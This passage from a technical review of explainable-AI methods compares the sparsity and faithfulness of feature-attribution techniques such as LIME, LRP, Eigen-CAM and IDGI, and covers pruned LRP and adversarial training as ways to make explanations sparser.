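In the follow-up Nemenyi test, two methods differ significantly only if their average ranks are more than 5.34 apart. With eleven methods, the largest possible gap is 10. LIME's average rank was 1.12, which differed significantly from the ranks of plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), Occlusion and RISE. It did not differ significantly from the rank of gradient × input, which was about 3.4 when calculated from the published scores. AttnLRP was excluded because the test needs a result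 from every model.

The test is cautious because it accounts for all 55 possible pairs of methods and uses only eight models. Someone who had planned to compare only LIME and gradient × input could reasonably draw a stronger conclusion. If each were equally likely to be sparser on any given model, the same method would be sparser on all eight less than 1% of the time. So the difference in scores is probably real, although it may come from how the benchmark set up and scored the methods.

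### Super-pixels and pixels

Nishankar and colleagues warn against using sparseness to rank the quality of explanations. They argue that LIME can score as sparser just because its maps are coarser, since it assigns weights to super-pixels while gradient methods assign them to pixels.

The non-zero count depends on whether we count super-pixels, pixels or input values. A 224 × 224 colour image has 50,176 pixels and 150,528 input values, since each pixel has three colour channels. Suppose LIME divides the image into 50 super-pixels of equal size and selects five. The explanation then has 5 non-zero weights. If each weight is copied to every pixel in its super-pixel, the count becomes about 5,000 pixels or about 15,000 input values.

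Now suppose that a pixel-based method gives equal weights to 1,000 pixels, 20 in each super-pixel. Which explanation is sparser depends on the unit:

| | LIME | Pixel-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero weights as returned | 5 | 1,000 |
| Non-zero pixels | About 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Non-zero regions | 5 | 50 |
| Gini index over pixels | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Gini index over regions | 0.90 | 0 |

LIME's Gini index is the same in both rows because copying every weight the same number of times does not change the index, so coarseness alone does not raise the score. Averaging a pixel map's absolute weights within equal-sized regions never raises its Gini index, which suggests that the metric favours fine maps over coarse ones. The benchmark also includes coarse maps that are not sparse. RISE has the lowest scores in the table, and Grad-CAM is less sparse than gradient × input on five of the eight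 models.

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, make the opposite complaint to Nishankar and colleagues. In their benchmark, complexity metrics ranked Grad-CAM and similar methods as complex, although these methods' maps looked more localised and less noisy than most. They attribute this to the metrics treating every pixel independently, which favours methods that pick out a few individual pixels.

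Coarse units can also make LIME sparser because positive and negative effects within a region cancel. Suppose that in each of 45 of the 50 regions, half of the pixel-based method's 20 weights are positive, half are negative, and they sum to zero. Adding up the weights in each region would then leave five non-zero regions, as many as LIME has. LIME's weights already reflect the net effect of removing a whole region. The benchmark took the absolute value of every pixel's weight before scoring, so the gradient methods' positive and negative weights could not cancel.

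A fairer comparison would add up each method's signed weights within the same regions before taking absolute values and measuring sparsity. LIME's weight for each super-pixel would first have to be divided among its pixels, because otherwise larger super-pixels would count for more. A fixed grid of regions would be more neutral than LIME's own super-pixels, whose boundaries would suit LIME best. Repeating the comparison with a finer grid would show whether the methods' sparsity ranking depends on region size.

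Saifullah and colleagues pooled weights in a similar way for documents, and LIME still ranked among the least complex methods, unlike gradient × input. The difference in units may therefore not explain all of LIME's lead. *NObSP* (2026) also removes whole regions rather than single pixels when it tests the faithfulness of coarse maps, and it cautions that no metric is neutral across families of methods.

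### Absolute values and rescaling

Nishankar and colleagues describe two steps before scoring: they took the absolute value of each weight, then rescaled each map so that its smallest value became 0 and its largest became 1. This is called min-max scaling:

rescaled weight = (|w| − smallest |w|) / (largest |w| − smallest |w|).

If a map already contains a zero, rescaling only divides the weights by a constant, so neither the non-zero count nor the Gini index changes. Otherwise, rescaling turns the smallest weights into zeros. For example, if four equal regions have weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, rescaling changes them to 1, 0.33, 0 and 0. The non-zero count falls from 4 to 2 and the Gini index rises from 0.21 to 0.63, although the explanation has not changed.

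Subtracting the smallest weight usually has a larger effect on maps with few regions. The smallest of 50,176 pixel weights is likely to be very close to zero, so subtracting it makes little difference. But the smallest of 15 or 50 super-pixel weights may be substantial, and subtracting it sets a thousand pixels or more to zero.

The order of the steps also matters. If the weights are −0.4, 0, 0 and 0.6, taking absolute values before min-max scaling keeps both zeros. Scaling the signed weights gives 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 1, so the two irrelevant features have non-zero weights and the strongest evidence against the class has a weight of zero.

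Quantus avoids these problems by default because it takes absolute values and divides by the largest weight. Xplique averages an image's colour channels before it calculates sparseness. If it averages the signed weights, a pixel with channel weights of 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1 gets a weight of zero, whereas averaging the absolute values would give 0.2.

However, min-max scaling may not have affected the benchmark's sparseness scores. RISE's Gini index of 0.03 means that two randomly chosen pixels differ on average by only 6% of the mean weight. That is implausible for a smooth map that runs from 0 to 1, but plausible for an unscaled RISE map, which gives every pixel a similar positive weight. If the metric used unscaled maps, min-max scaling cannot explain LIME's lead.

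### Heatmaps drawn over the image

In *Explainability Fact Sheets*, Sokol and Flach (2020) consider sparsity unnecessary for LIME explanations of images and text, because the explanation is laid over the original image or sentence. They still list parsimony among the general requirements for a usable explanation, meaning that it should not overwhelm people with unnecessary information. But someone looking at a heatmap sees a coloured patch on a dog's head rather than 50,000 separate numbers, and the picture shows what the patch refers to.

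This is a good objection to counting pixels, but scattered heatmaps are still hard to read. A heatmap that highlights 5,000 pixels on a dog's head is clear at a glance, but if the same weights are scattered over the dog, the grass and the sky, it is hard to tell what mattered. The non-zero count and the Gini index are identical in both cases because neither depends on where the weights are. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compared six methods on six ImageNet classifiers, and none of five measures of concentration, including the Gini index, ranked the methods in the same order as a measure of visual noise.

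A map can also be readable without being sparse. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, give the example of a satellite image that is almost entirely forest. Occlusion highlighted the forest evenly, and its map was easy to interpret despite a sparseness score of only 0.08. LRP highlighted a small area and scored 0.47. Klotz and colleagues call the LRP map misleading, but it could be accurate, because a classifier may need only a few trees to recognise a forest. The sparseness scores don't measure whether a map is accurate.

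For images, it might be better to count separate highlighted patches than pixels. A similar problem arises with text when an overlay slightly shades all 200 words of a post. People have to work out which shades matter, even though they don't have to memorise a list. Sokol and Flach suggest showing only the top words for and against the prediction.

### Why the order differs from the security results

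Studies of image classifiers also disagree with each other, so the type of data cannot be the whole explanation. The benchmark by Klein and colleagues covered photographs, retinal scans and satellite images. LRP ranked first of 17 methods on all three complexity metrics, including the Gini index. Gradient × input had an average rank of 4.3 and LIME 6.7.

| Study | Inputs | Measure | Order, sparsest first |
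|---|---|---|---|
| Warnecke and colleagues | Apps, PDF files and code | MAZ area | LRP, LIME |
| Nishankar and colleagues | Photographs | Gini index | LIME, AttnLRP, gradient × input (on ViT-B/16) |
| Klein and colleagues | Photographs, retinal scans, satellite images | Three complexity metrics | LRP, gradient × input, LIME |
| Klotz and colleagues | Satellite images | Gini index | LRP on two data sets, LIME on one |
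| Klotz and colleagues | Satellite images | Entropy | LIME on all three data sets |

LIME's settings probably explain part of the disagreement. Nishankar and colleagues ran LIME through Captum, whose default Lasso sets small weights to zero. If they kept that default, the Lasso penalty caused some of LIME's sparsity. However, they describe LIME's linear model as typically a ridge regression, which would leave nearly every weight non-zero. Klotz and colleagues used ordinary linear regression, which has no penalty, on 15 super-pixels. LIME scored 0.58, 0.52 and 0.55 on their three data sets, against 0.55, 0.54 and 0.65 for LRP, so LIME had no consistent lead. Klein and colleagues fitted LIME to only ten altered inputs per explanation, which is too few to estimate the effects of many super-pixels reliably. Warnecke and colleagues used a penalty, but LIME was still less sparse than LRP.

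What counts as a feature may explain why the penalty was not enough in the security study. LIME had only 500 variants from which to estimate a weight for every instruction in an app, so noise probably spread small weights across many instructions. A photograph with 50 super-pixels has only 50 weights to estimate, and each super-pixel is large enough that removing it has a noticeable effect.

Zeros in the input probably matter less. The security scores seem to leave out absent features, so LRP's zeros for those features can hardly explain its lead. In the photographs, standardisation removes almost all exact zeros from the input. Multiplying by the input still affects concentration, because pixels close to the average colour get small weights. Gradient × input was sparser than plain gradients on all eight of Nishankar and colleagues' models, scoring 0.626 against 0.461 on ResNet-50, for example.

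Two sparsity measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Klotz and colleagues found LRP sparser than LIME on two of three data sets by the Gini index, but LIME simpler on all three by entropy. Similarly, LRP maps with many tiny weights would do better on the security study's MAZ area than on the Gini index. But the choice of measure cannot be the only reason the rankings differ, since LRP also came first on the Gini index in Klein and colleagues' benchmark.

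Each study also used a different version of LRP. Warnecke and colleagues used the ε-rule on small networks, and Nishankar and colleagues used AttnLRP on a transformer. Klein and colleagues combined the ε-rule and the γ-rule for convolutional networks, but for transformers they used a rule that keeps only positive contributions. To find out which of these differences reverses the order, researchers would have to explain the same classifier repeatedly, changing one factor at a time.

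## Sparse explanations that fail tests of faithfulness

A method's sparsity matters little if the few features it selects are the wrong ones. Three studies measured sparsity and also tested whether the explanations were right. In each, the sparsest method did badly on at least one test, though some of the tests are more convincing than others.

### LIME on time series

Rezaei and Liu explained two neural networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, that classify time series such as spoken digits, engine noise and heartbeats. The networks take raw series as input, but the researchers also explained them using other representations of the series. To explain a network by frequencies, for example, they put a layer in front of it that turns frequencies back into a time series, then ran the explanation methods on the combined network. They did the same for frequencies within short windows, differences between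 consecutive points, and heights above the series' lowest point. This gave 72 combinations of network, data set and representation.

Their faithfulness test sets every feature with a non-negligible weight to zero. The score is the share of inputs whose predicted class then changes. They report it together with their own sparsity measure, which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the sparsest. The table gives some of the results, with sparsity in brackets.

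| Network and data | Features | LIME | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, spoken digits | Points in time | 0% (–) | 88% (0.88) |
| ResNet, engine noise | Frequencies | 14% (–) | 90% (0.92) |
| ResNet, engine noise | Differences | 49% (–) | 51% (0.45) |
| ResNet, earthquakes | Differences | 86% (0.94) | 90% (0.68) |
| InceptionTime, heartbeats (ECG5000) | Heights | 93% (0.81) | 100% (0.43) |
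| InceptionTime, heartbeats (ECGFiveDays) | Differences | 96% (0.81) | 70% (0.80) |

Rezaei and Liu omit the sparsity score if fewer than half of the predictions change. Without this cut-off, an explanation that put all its weight on one randomly chosen point would get a perfect score of 1 and rank first. The cut-off is crude, since LIME failed with 49% on engine noise and gradient × input passed with 51%, but it stops a method from ranking first with sparse but unfaithful explanations.

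LIME reached 50% in 16 of the 72 combinations, while gradient × input did so in 63. Gradient × input changed more predictions than LIME in 67 combinations, the same number in four, and fewer in one. Rezaei and Liu describe LIME's explanations as highly sparse on most of the data sets, but mostly irrelevant.

LIME's settings probably explain much of this. The researchers used Captum's defaults where possible, which for LIME means a Lasso fitted to only 25 variants of the input. Such a fit normally has at most 25 non-zero weights, so at least 475 of the 500 points in an engine recording would get a weight of zero. With so few variants, LIME also has little chance of finding the right points.

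The test also favours dense explanations, because it removes every feature with a noticeable weight. If LIME marks 20 points and gradient × input marks 300, the test erases 4% of the recording for LIME and 60% for gradient × input. Erasing 60% of a recording may well change the prediction even if the points are badly chosen. LIME's low scores therefore show that erasing its few points rarely changed the prediction, but not that gradient × input chose its points better.

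### Eigen-CAM on images

*NObSP* compares four methods that produce coarse heatmaps from a convolutional network's internal activations. Eigen-CAM produced the sparsest of these maps for every combination of network and data set.

The paper defines sparseness as

S = 1 − ‖a‖₁ / (√n · ‖a‖₂),

where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the n weights' sizes and ‖a‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If k of the weights are equal and the rest are zero, S is 1 − √(k/n), so a map with equal weights on a quarter of the pixels scores 0.5. (The paper says that it calculated sparseness with Quantus, which would mean the Gini index and a score of 0.75 for the same map.)

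To measure faithfulness, the researchers divided each heatmap into square patches and ranked them by average weight. They then set the patches to zero in ten steps, starting with the highest-ranked, and recorded how far the probability of the class fell. The Region Deletion score is the area under the curve of these drops. A higher score is better, unlike for descriptive accuracy in the security study, where lower is better.

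| Average | Eigen-CAM | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | NObSP-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparseness (9 combinations) | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Region Deletion (24 combinations) | 0.572 | 0.606 | 0.597 | 0.594 |

Eigen-CAM had the lowest Region Deletion score, or tied for the lowest, in 21 of the 24 combinations. Its average is only about 6% below Grad-CAM's, so its maps were worse but not useless. The gap is still unlikely to be due to chance, because all methods explained the same images and a gap a third as large, between Grad-CAM and NObSP-CAM, was statistically significant.

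Eigen-CAM does worse because it never uses the class score. *Eigen-CAM* (Bany Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) takes the activations of the last convolutional layer and finds their first principal component, the combination of channels that accounts for the most activation. The heatmap shows how strongly each location activates that combination. Suppose a photograph has four regions and the layer has two channels, one that responds to glare and one to fur. The score for "dog" depends only on fur.

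| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glare channel | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fur channel | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Activations weighted by their effect on "dog" | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The squared activations add up to 64 for glare and 18 for fur, so the first principal component is the glare channel. Eigen-CAM's map is sparser than the correct map, with one non-zero region (region 1) instead of two (regions 2 and 3). But removing region 1 leaves the score for "dog" unchanged, while removing regions 2 and 3 reduces it to zero. Eigen-CAM would return the same map for "cat" or any other class.

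In practice, the strongest activations often come from the object the network recognises. Eigen-CAM had the best Region Deletion scores of the four methods for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two datasets of small images.

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin present Eigen-CAM's independence from the class as an advantage, because they want to locate objects even when the classifier is wrong. When they altered images slightly so that the network misclassified them, the maps hardly changed. However, a map that stays the same when the prediction changes cannot explain the new prediction. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) likewise notes that Eigen-CAM does not reflect the contribution to the class prediction.

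### Squared gradients

In the third case, *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* compares methods by the Gini index, and IDGI, a variant of integrated gradients, was usually the sparsest. Both methods move in steps from a black image to the actual one and divide the change in the output at each step among the pixels. Integrated gradients divides it roughly in proportion to the pixels' gradients, and IDGI in proportion to their squared gradients. If one pixel has a gradient of 10 and 99 others have a gradient of 1, the first pixel gets 9% of the change under integrated gradients and 50% under IDGI.

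Gradients in deep networks are irregular, and a tiny change to an image can sharply change individual gradients. IDGI squares the gradients, which makes the largest ones dominate. According to the paper, its attribution is therefore concentrated on a few of these irregularities, which raises its score on the Gini index. The paper's own method, ERIG, spreads the weight more evenly unless some gradients are much larger than the rest. These results are for one vision transformer, ViT-Base.

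| | IDGI | ERIG | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index (higher is sparser) | 0.930 | 0.841 | 0.700 | 0.648 |
| Overlap with the object (higher is better) | 0.007 | 0.120 | 0.054 | 0.115 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.494 | 0.490 | 0.649 | 0.798 |

IDGI had the lowest overlap with the object on all six networks. But it was always among the best two methods on deletion, which tests what the model relies on, so it did not fail that test. Deletion depends only on how a method ranks the pixels, not on how much weight the top ones hold, and squaring the gradients at any one step does not change their order by size.

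The overlap score is also weak evidence that IDGI's few pixels are in the wrong place. The score divides the area shared by the highlighted pixels and the object by the total area they cover together. If a map highlights 50 pixels, all of them on an object of 10,000 pixels, the overlap is only 0.005. A very sparse map will therefore score badly wherever its pixels are. A classifier may also rely on the background, for example by using water to recognise a boat, and a faithful map should then highlight the water.

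### Why sparsity scores cannot detect a wrong explanation

The same paper also points out that scrambling a heatmap's pixels does not change its Gini index or entropy, which is true regardless of how good IDGI is.

No count or concentration score that uses only the sizes of the weights can distinguish a correct attribution vector from one that puts the same weights on the wrong features. Let w be an attribution vector and w′ the same weights in a different order. Sorting both by size gives the same list. The non-zero count, the thresholded count, the MAZ area, the Gini index and entropy can all be calculated from that list alone, so each has the same value for w and w′.

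In the loan example, there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to assign method A's three non-zero weights to the ten features. All 720 explanations have a count of 3 and the same Gini index, but at most one of them can be correct.

Some scores depend on location, such as how well a heatmap compresses as an image file, so scrambling the heatmap changes them. However, they cannot detect a wrong explanation, because they do not use the model. Suppose one bank's model relies only on income and another's only on savings. An explanation that puts all its weight on income gets the same score for both models, although it is wrong for the second. Effective complexity avoids this problem because it uses the model.

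### When sparsity can decide

Sparsity still matters when two explanations are equally faithful, because the shorter one gives the reader less to check. On the earthquake data, LIME and gradient × input changed similar shares of ResNet's predictions (86% and 90%), but LIME's explanations were much sparser (0.94 against 0.68). Most readers would reasonably prefer LIME's here. Its result is more impressive because the test favours dense explanations.

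LIME was also the sparser method in 13 of the 16 combinations for which Rezaei and Liu report both methods' sparsity. In most of these it changed fewer predictions than the other method, so anyone choosing it would have to decide how much faithfulness to give up for a shorter explanation, and sparsity alone is not enough to decide that.

Some faithfulness tests already reward compact explanations. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, point out that removing features in ranked order measures correctness and compactness together. The prediction collapses quickly only if the model relies on a few features and the explanation ranks them first. Adding a separate sparsity score to such a test may therefore count compactness twice.

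### The limits of removal tests

Using sparsity to break ties requires reliably telling whether two explanations are equally faithful, and removal tests are not fully reliable. A network needs a value for every input, so "removing" a feature means replacing its value with another. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say that researchers should report, among other choices, what they take a feature's absence to mean.

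The choice of replacement value can decide which method scores best. Suppose a model's output is 3x₁ + x₂ and the input is (1, 5). Setting x₁ to zero changes the output by 3 and setting x₂ to zero changes it by 5, so x₂ seems more important. If the test instead adds random noise that averages 0.5, the changes average 1.5 and 0.5, so x₁ seems more important. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved that for linear models, gradient × input gets the best possible deletion score when the replacement is zero, while plain gradients do when the test adds uniform noise. They also compared more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50 and found that the deletion ranking depended heavily on the replacement. Rezaei and Liu's test uses zeros, which gives gradient × input another advantage over LIME.

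The replacement can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. When hundreds of black squares cover a photograph, the network may respond to the squares themselves, and a fall in the score may then reflect the strange input rather than the missing evidence. Picard and colleagues found that, among the existing replacements they tested, those that removed more information also made the images more abnormal to the network. Insertion, which starts from an image made entirely of the replacement and adds back the highest-ranked pixels, gave steadier rankings than deletion. But 80% of its score came from images far from the normal data, so steadier rankings do not make it more trustworthy.

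A replacement value may even count as evidence for a class. Baer and colleagues tested time-series classifiers and found that removal affected some classes much more than others, probably because the networks had learned to associate values such as zero with a particular class. This may explain why seven of the nine methods in Rezaei and Liu's study scored 51% or 52% when they attributed ResNet's classifications of engine noise to points in time. If the network assigns almost any recording that is mostly zeros to the first of the two classes, erasing most of a recording changes nearly every prediction of the second class and almost none of the first. With classes of similar size, any dense explanation would then score about 50%, however it ranked the points.

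*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) summarises several proposed repairs. ROAR retrains the model on inputs with features removed, so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar. But the explanation was about the original model, and the retrained one may learn to rely on other features. ROAD fills the gaps with estimated values instead of retraining. It also addresses the problem that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class, as when the missing pixels form the outline of a bird.

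The video paper generates a new version of the input without the content in question and, as a control, deletes an equal amount of randomly chosen content. A similar control would improve the comparison of LIME with gradient × input on time series. If LIME marks 20 points, the control should remove 20 random points, and if gradient × input marks 300, the control should remove 300. Each method would then get credit only for changing more predictions than random removal does.

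## Making attributions sparser by pruning relevance or retraining the model

A bank that wants a shorter explanation for a rejected loan can edit the explanation or retrain the model. It could delete home ownership from the attribution vector, though the model would still use that feature, or retrain the model to depend less on it, which would shrink the feature's weight. The two explanations may have the same non-zero count, even though only retraining changes the model.

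### How pruned LRP works

Yanez Sarmiento, Witzke and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Explanations of Neural Networks Using Pruned Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, edit the explanation while LRP is still computing it. They designed the method for data such as genome sequences, where people can't easily tell relevant features from noise by eye. At each hidden layer, pruned LRP does the following:

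1. It assigns relevance to the layer's units with an ordinary LRP rule.
2. It sets the smallest relevances to zero, removing as many units as it can without exceeding a share p of the layer's total.
3. It redistributes the removed relevance among the remaining units and moves on to the layer below.

It treats positive and negative relevance separately, so units with strongly negative relevance survive.

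Suppose a network has three inputs, all equal to 1:

h₁ = ReLU(7x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(1.2x₃)

h₃ = ReLU(0.8x₃)

y = h₁ + h₂ + h₃

The output is 10, and the hidden units have relevances of 8, 1.2 and 0.8. With p = 20%, pruned LRP removes h₂ and h₃, which together account for 2 of the 10. It then raises the relevance of h₁ from 8 to 10 and divides it between x₁ and x₂ in the ratio 7 to 1.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Total |
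|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Pruned LRP (p = 20%) | 8.75 | 1.25 | 0 | 10 |
| Two largest weights from LRP-0 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 9 |

The non-zero count falls from 3 to 2, but the model still uses x₃. Setting x₃ to zero would lower the output from 10 to 8.

A larger p makes the explanation sparser but, unlike LIME's K, does not limit the number of features. Removing 20% of the relevance eliminates two of the three units in the example, but it would eliminate only 20 units in a layer of 100 with equal relevance.

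PLRP-λ redistributes the removed relevance by multiplying the remaining relevances by a common factor, here 10/8 = 1.25. PLRP-M instead sets the activations of the removed units to zero and applies the LRP rule again. Both give the same result in this example, but in larger networks PLRP-M can reverse the sign of a unit's relevance, because it changes how much positive and negative relevance the unit receives from the units above.

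Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues do not prune the input layer, because that would only apply a cut-off to the finished explanation. An input feature therefore gets zero relevance only if pruning removes every unit that would have passed relevance to it, or if ordinary LRP would give it zero anyway.

Tuning p for every layer takes a lot of work, so the paper also proposes a stopping rule based on the ratio of sparsity gained to relevance lost with each removal. Suppose sparsity is the share of units with zero relevance. Removing h₃ raises sparsity by 33 percentage points and loses 8% of the relevance, a ratio of about 4. The ratio is about 3 for h₂ and 0.4 for h₁. With a minimum ratio of 1, which the paper calls a natural choice, pruning stops after h₂.

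Keeping the total constant can hide how much relevance the explanation has lost. If all relevance is positive and each of ten successive layers loses 15% of what reaches it, about 20% of the original relevance remains. PLRP-λ scales that remainder back up to the full output score.

### Results on images and genome sequences

Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues tested pruned LRP on the image classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with values of p from 0 to 95%. The Gini index and the share of relevance inside the main object's outline both rose steeply even when p was below 20%. The share inside the outline fell at high values of p, when pruning began to remove relevance from the object itself. PLRP-λ increased both scores faster than PLRP-M.

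In a faithfulness test that altered the highest-ranked features first, pruned LRP did slightly worse than ordinary LRP, except for PLRP-M with p below 30%. At p = 15%, the score fell about as steeply as for ordinary LRP while the top features were altered, and the gap came from features further down the ranking. This is expected, because pruning mostly discards information about weaker features. Someone who reads only the top-ranked features therefore loses little, at least at low values of p.

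The genome experiment used artificial DNA sequences of 250 letters containing known patterns, called motifs. Pruning again raised the Gini index, and the share of relevance on the motifs generally rose with p. The researchers did not measure faithfulness here because they considered small changes to discrete letters ill-defined. A higher share of relevance on the motifs is weaker evidence of faithfulness than a direct measurement, since the network may also have relied on letters outside them.

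The Gini index was probably at least 0.75 even before pruning, because each letter is coded as one 1 and three 0s, and many LRP rules assign no relevance to inputs of zero.

### Keeping the k largest weights

A simpler way to shorten an explanation is to compute it as usual, keep the k largest weights and set the rest to zero. This works for any attribution method and lets the user set the number of non-zero weights directly. For example, LRP truncated to ten features has the same non-zero count as LIME with K = 10.

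Truncation ranks features by their final weights, while pruned LRP removes weak hidden units as relevance passes back through the network. In the example, keeping the two largest weights retains x₃ and drops x₂. Pruned LRP instead retains x₂, which shares a strong unit with x₁, and drops x₃, because it prunes both of the weak units that pass relevance to x₃.

Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues show a DNA sequence in which pruned LRP kept motif letters that had less relevance than noise elsewhere. A cut-off high enough to remove the noise would have removed those letters too. Pruning has an advantage here if the other letters are noise. But in the three-input example, x₃ matters more to the output than x₂, so truncation gives the more faithful list. The paper does not compare the two approaches numerically.

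Truncation is also easier to check. It does not change the order of the top k features, so a test that removes up to k of them gives the same result as before. The missing relevance is also visible. The weights in the example add up to 9 instead of 10, so one can report that the truncated explanation omits 10% of the total.

### Why adversarial training shrinks weak features

Chalasani and colleagues instead changed the model through adversarial training. In this method, an attacker changes each training input slightly to raise the model's error as much as possible, and the model then learns from the altered input. In their version, the attacker can change each feature by up to ε.

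Consider a one-layer spam filter. After centring, one feature averages +0.5 for spam and −0.5 for other messages, while a weaker one averages +0.05 and −0.05. The filter gives both features positive weights. With ε = 0.1, the attacker lowers both features in spam and raises them in other messages:

| Average value | Spam | Other messages |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature, original | +0.50 | −0.50 |
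| Strong feature, attacked | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| Weak feature, original | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Weak feature, attacked | −0.05 | +0.05 |

The strong feature still distinguishes spam from other messages, but the weak one is now associated with the wrong class. Any positive weight on it makes the filter worse on the altered messages, so training pushes that weight towards zero. Ordinary training doesn't do this, since the weak feature helps a little.

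Chalasani and colleagues proved a more general version of this. If a feature is independent of the others within each class, the average change in the size of its weight in one training step is at most

c · (a − ε),

where a is the feature's strength in the direction of its weight (0.5 and 0.05 here) and c is a positive factor that tends to be larger when the model makes larger errors. When ε exceeds a, the weight shrinks on average. The result describes single training steps of a one-layer model, not the final weights of a deep network.

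In a one-layer model, integrated gradients divides the change in output from the baseline u to the input x among the features in proportion to

(xᵢ − uᵢ) · wᵢ,

so a feature with a model weight of zero gets no attribution.

L1 regularisation, the Lasso's penalty on Σ|wᵢ|, also pushes weights towards zero. Training against the attack has a similar effect because the attack can worsen a one-layer model's score by up to ε · Σ|wᵢ|. The L1 penalty is the same for every example, but the loss combines the attack's effect on the score with the model's original score for each example, so examples that the model already classifies confidently push the weights towards zero less strongly.

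### Gini scores and accuracy

Chalasani and colleagues trained convolutional networks on three image data sets and logistic regression models on two tabular ones, for classifying mushrooms and spam. They explained the models with integrated gradients and DeepSHAP, a variant of DeepLIFT. The table shows how much each kind of training raised the average Gini index and lowered accuracy, compared with ordinary training.

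| Data and method | Gini gain, adversarial | Gini gain, L1 | Accuracy loss, adversarial | Accuracy loss, L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, integrated gradients | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| MNIST, DeepSHAP | 0.06 | 0.007 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, integrated gradients | 0.06 | 0.008 | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, DeepSHAP | 0.08 | 0.003 | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, integrated gradients | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.57% | 1.51% |
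| Mushroom, integrated gradients | 0.06 | 0.06 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Spambase, integrated gradients | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.9% | 0.1% |

DeepSHAP gave almost the same Gini scores as integrated gradients on the tabular data. The gains on MNIST were small partly because its images are mostly black, so attributions were already sparse after ordinary training.

On images, adversarial training raised the Gini index much more than L1 regularisation did. On CIFAR-10, it also lost less accuracy. The two methods lost different amounts of accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so those results alone don't show which method has the better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. Chalasani and colleagues also varied the strength of both kinds of training and found a better trade-off for adversarial training, especially on images.

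On tabular data, the two were nearly equal, and L1 regularisation was arguably the better choice for spam. This fits the theory, since every parameter in logistic regression belongs to one input feature. In a deep network, the L1 penalty acts on parameters in all layers, and most of those parameters don't belong to any one pixel.

### Later tests of adversarial training

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) repeated the comparison using plain gradients and integrated gradients. ImageNette is a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

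| Gini index | Gradients, ordinary model | Gradients, adversarial model | Integrated gradients, ordinary model | Integrated gradients, adversarial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| ImageNette | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Adversarial training made the explanations sparser in every case, but it reduced accuracy far more than in the 2020 study. Accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette. The Gini scores cover only images that all the models classified correctly, so they exclude any image that adversarial training caused a model to misclassify.

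The sparser explanations were about as faithful as before, or more so. On CIFAR-10, the ROAD score for integrated gradients rose from 0.42 to 0.49 (higher is better). This score also depends on how sensitive each model is to missing pixels, so it is less reliable for comparing models than for comparing methods on one model. However, explanations of the adversarially trained models changed more relative to changes in the output. Adding a layer that blurs the network's internal activations reduced this problem and kept most of the gain in sparsity.

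*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to two-layer ReLU networks. If every feature can change by a small ε, the output can change by up to about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Making the model robust therefore acts like an L1 penalty on the gradient. The proof covers a close variant of adversarial training, in the limit as the data and number of hidden units grow and the attacks shrink.

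They also found that training with small attacks produced sparser gradients on CIFAR-10 while keeping accuracy comparable to that of ordinary training.

Adversarial training produced few exact zeros, though. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, most gradient components were extremely close to zero without reaching it, so the non-zero count would barely change. A count of components above a small threshold would fall, but it can also fall just because all the gradients shrink. Lunk and colleagues therefore also used the Hoyer measure, which ignores overall scale and runs from 0 for equal weights to 1 for a single non-zero weight. In two-layer networks that distinguish frogs from ships, adversarial training raised this measure from about 0.12 to 0.20.

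The kind of attack also matters. When Lunk and colleagues limited the total squared change to the image instead of the change to each pixel, the Hoyer measure did not rise. Under this limit, an attack does the most damage by concentrating on the features with the largest gradients, so even a large number of weak features adds little to the damage.

The effect also does not appear on every data set. Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller is Better*, trained classifiers on American and German traffic signs. Adversarial training lowered the Gini index by 0.03 to 0.05 on the American signs and raised it by only 0.01 to 0.03 on the German ones. The attacks were a tenth the size of those Bhusal and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, but training another network on the American signs with attacks of the larger size also slightly lowered the index.

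### Removing parameters from the model

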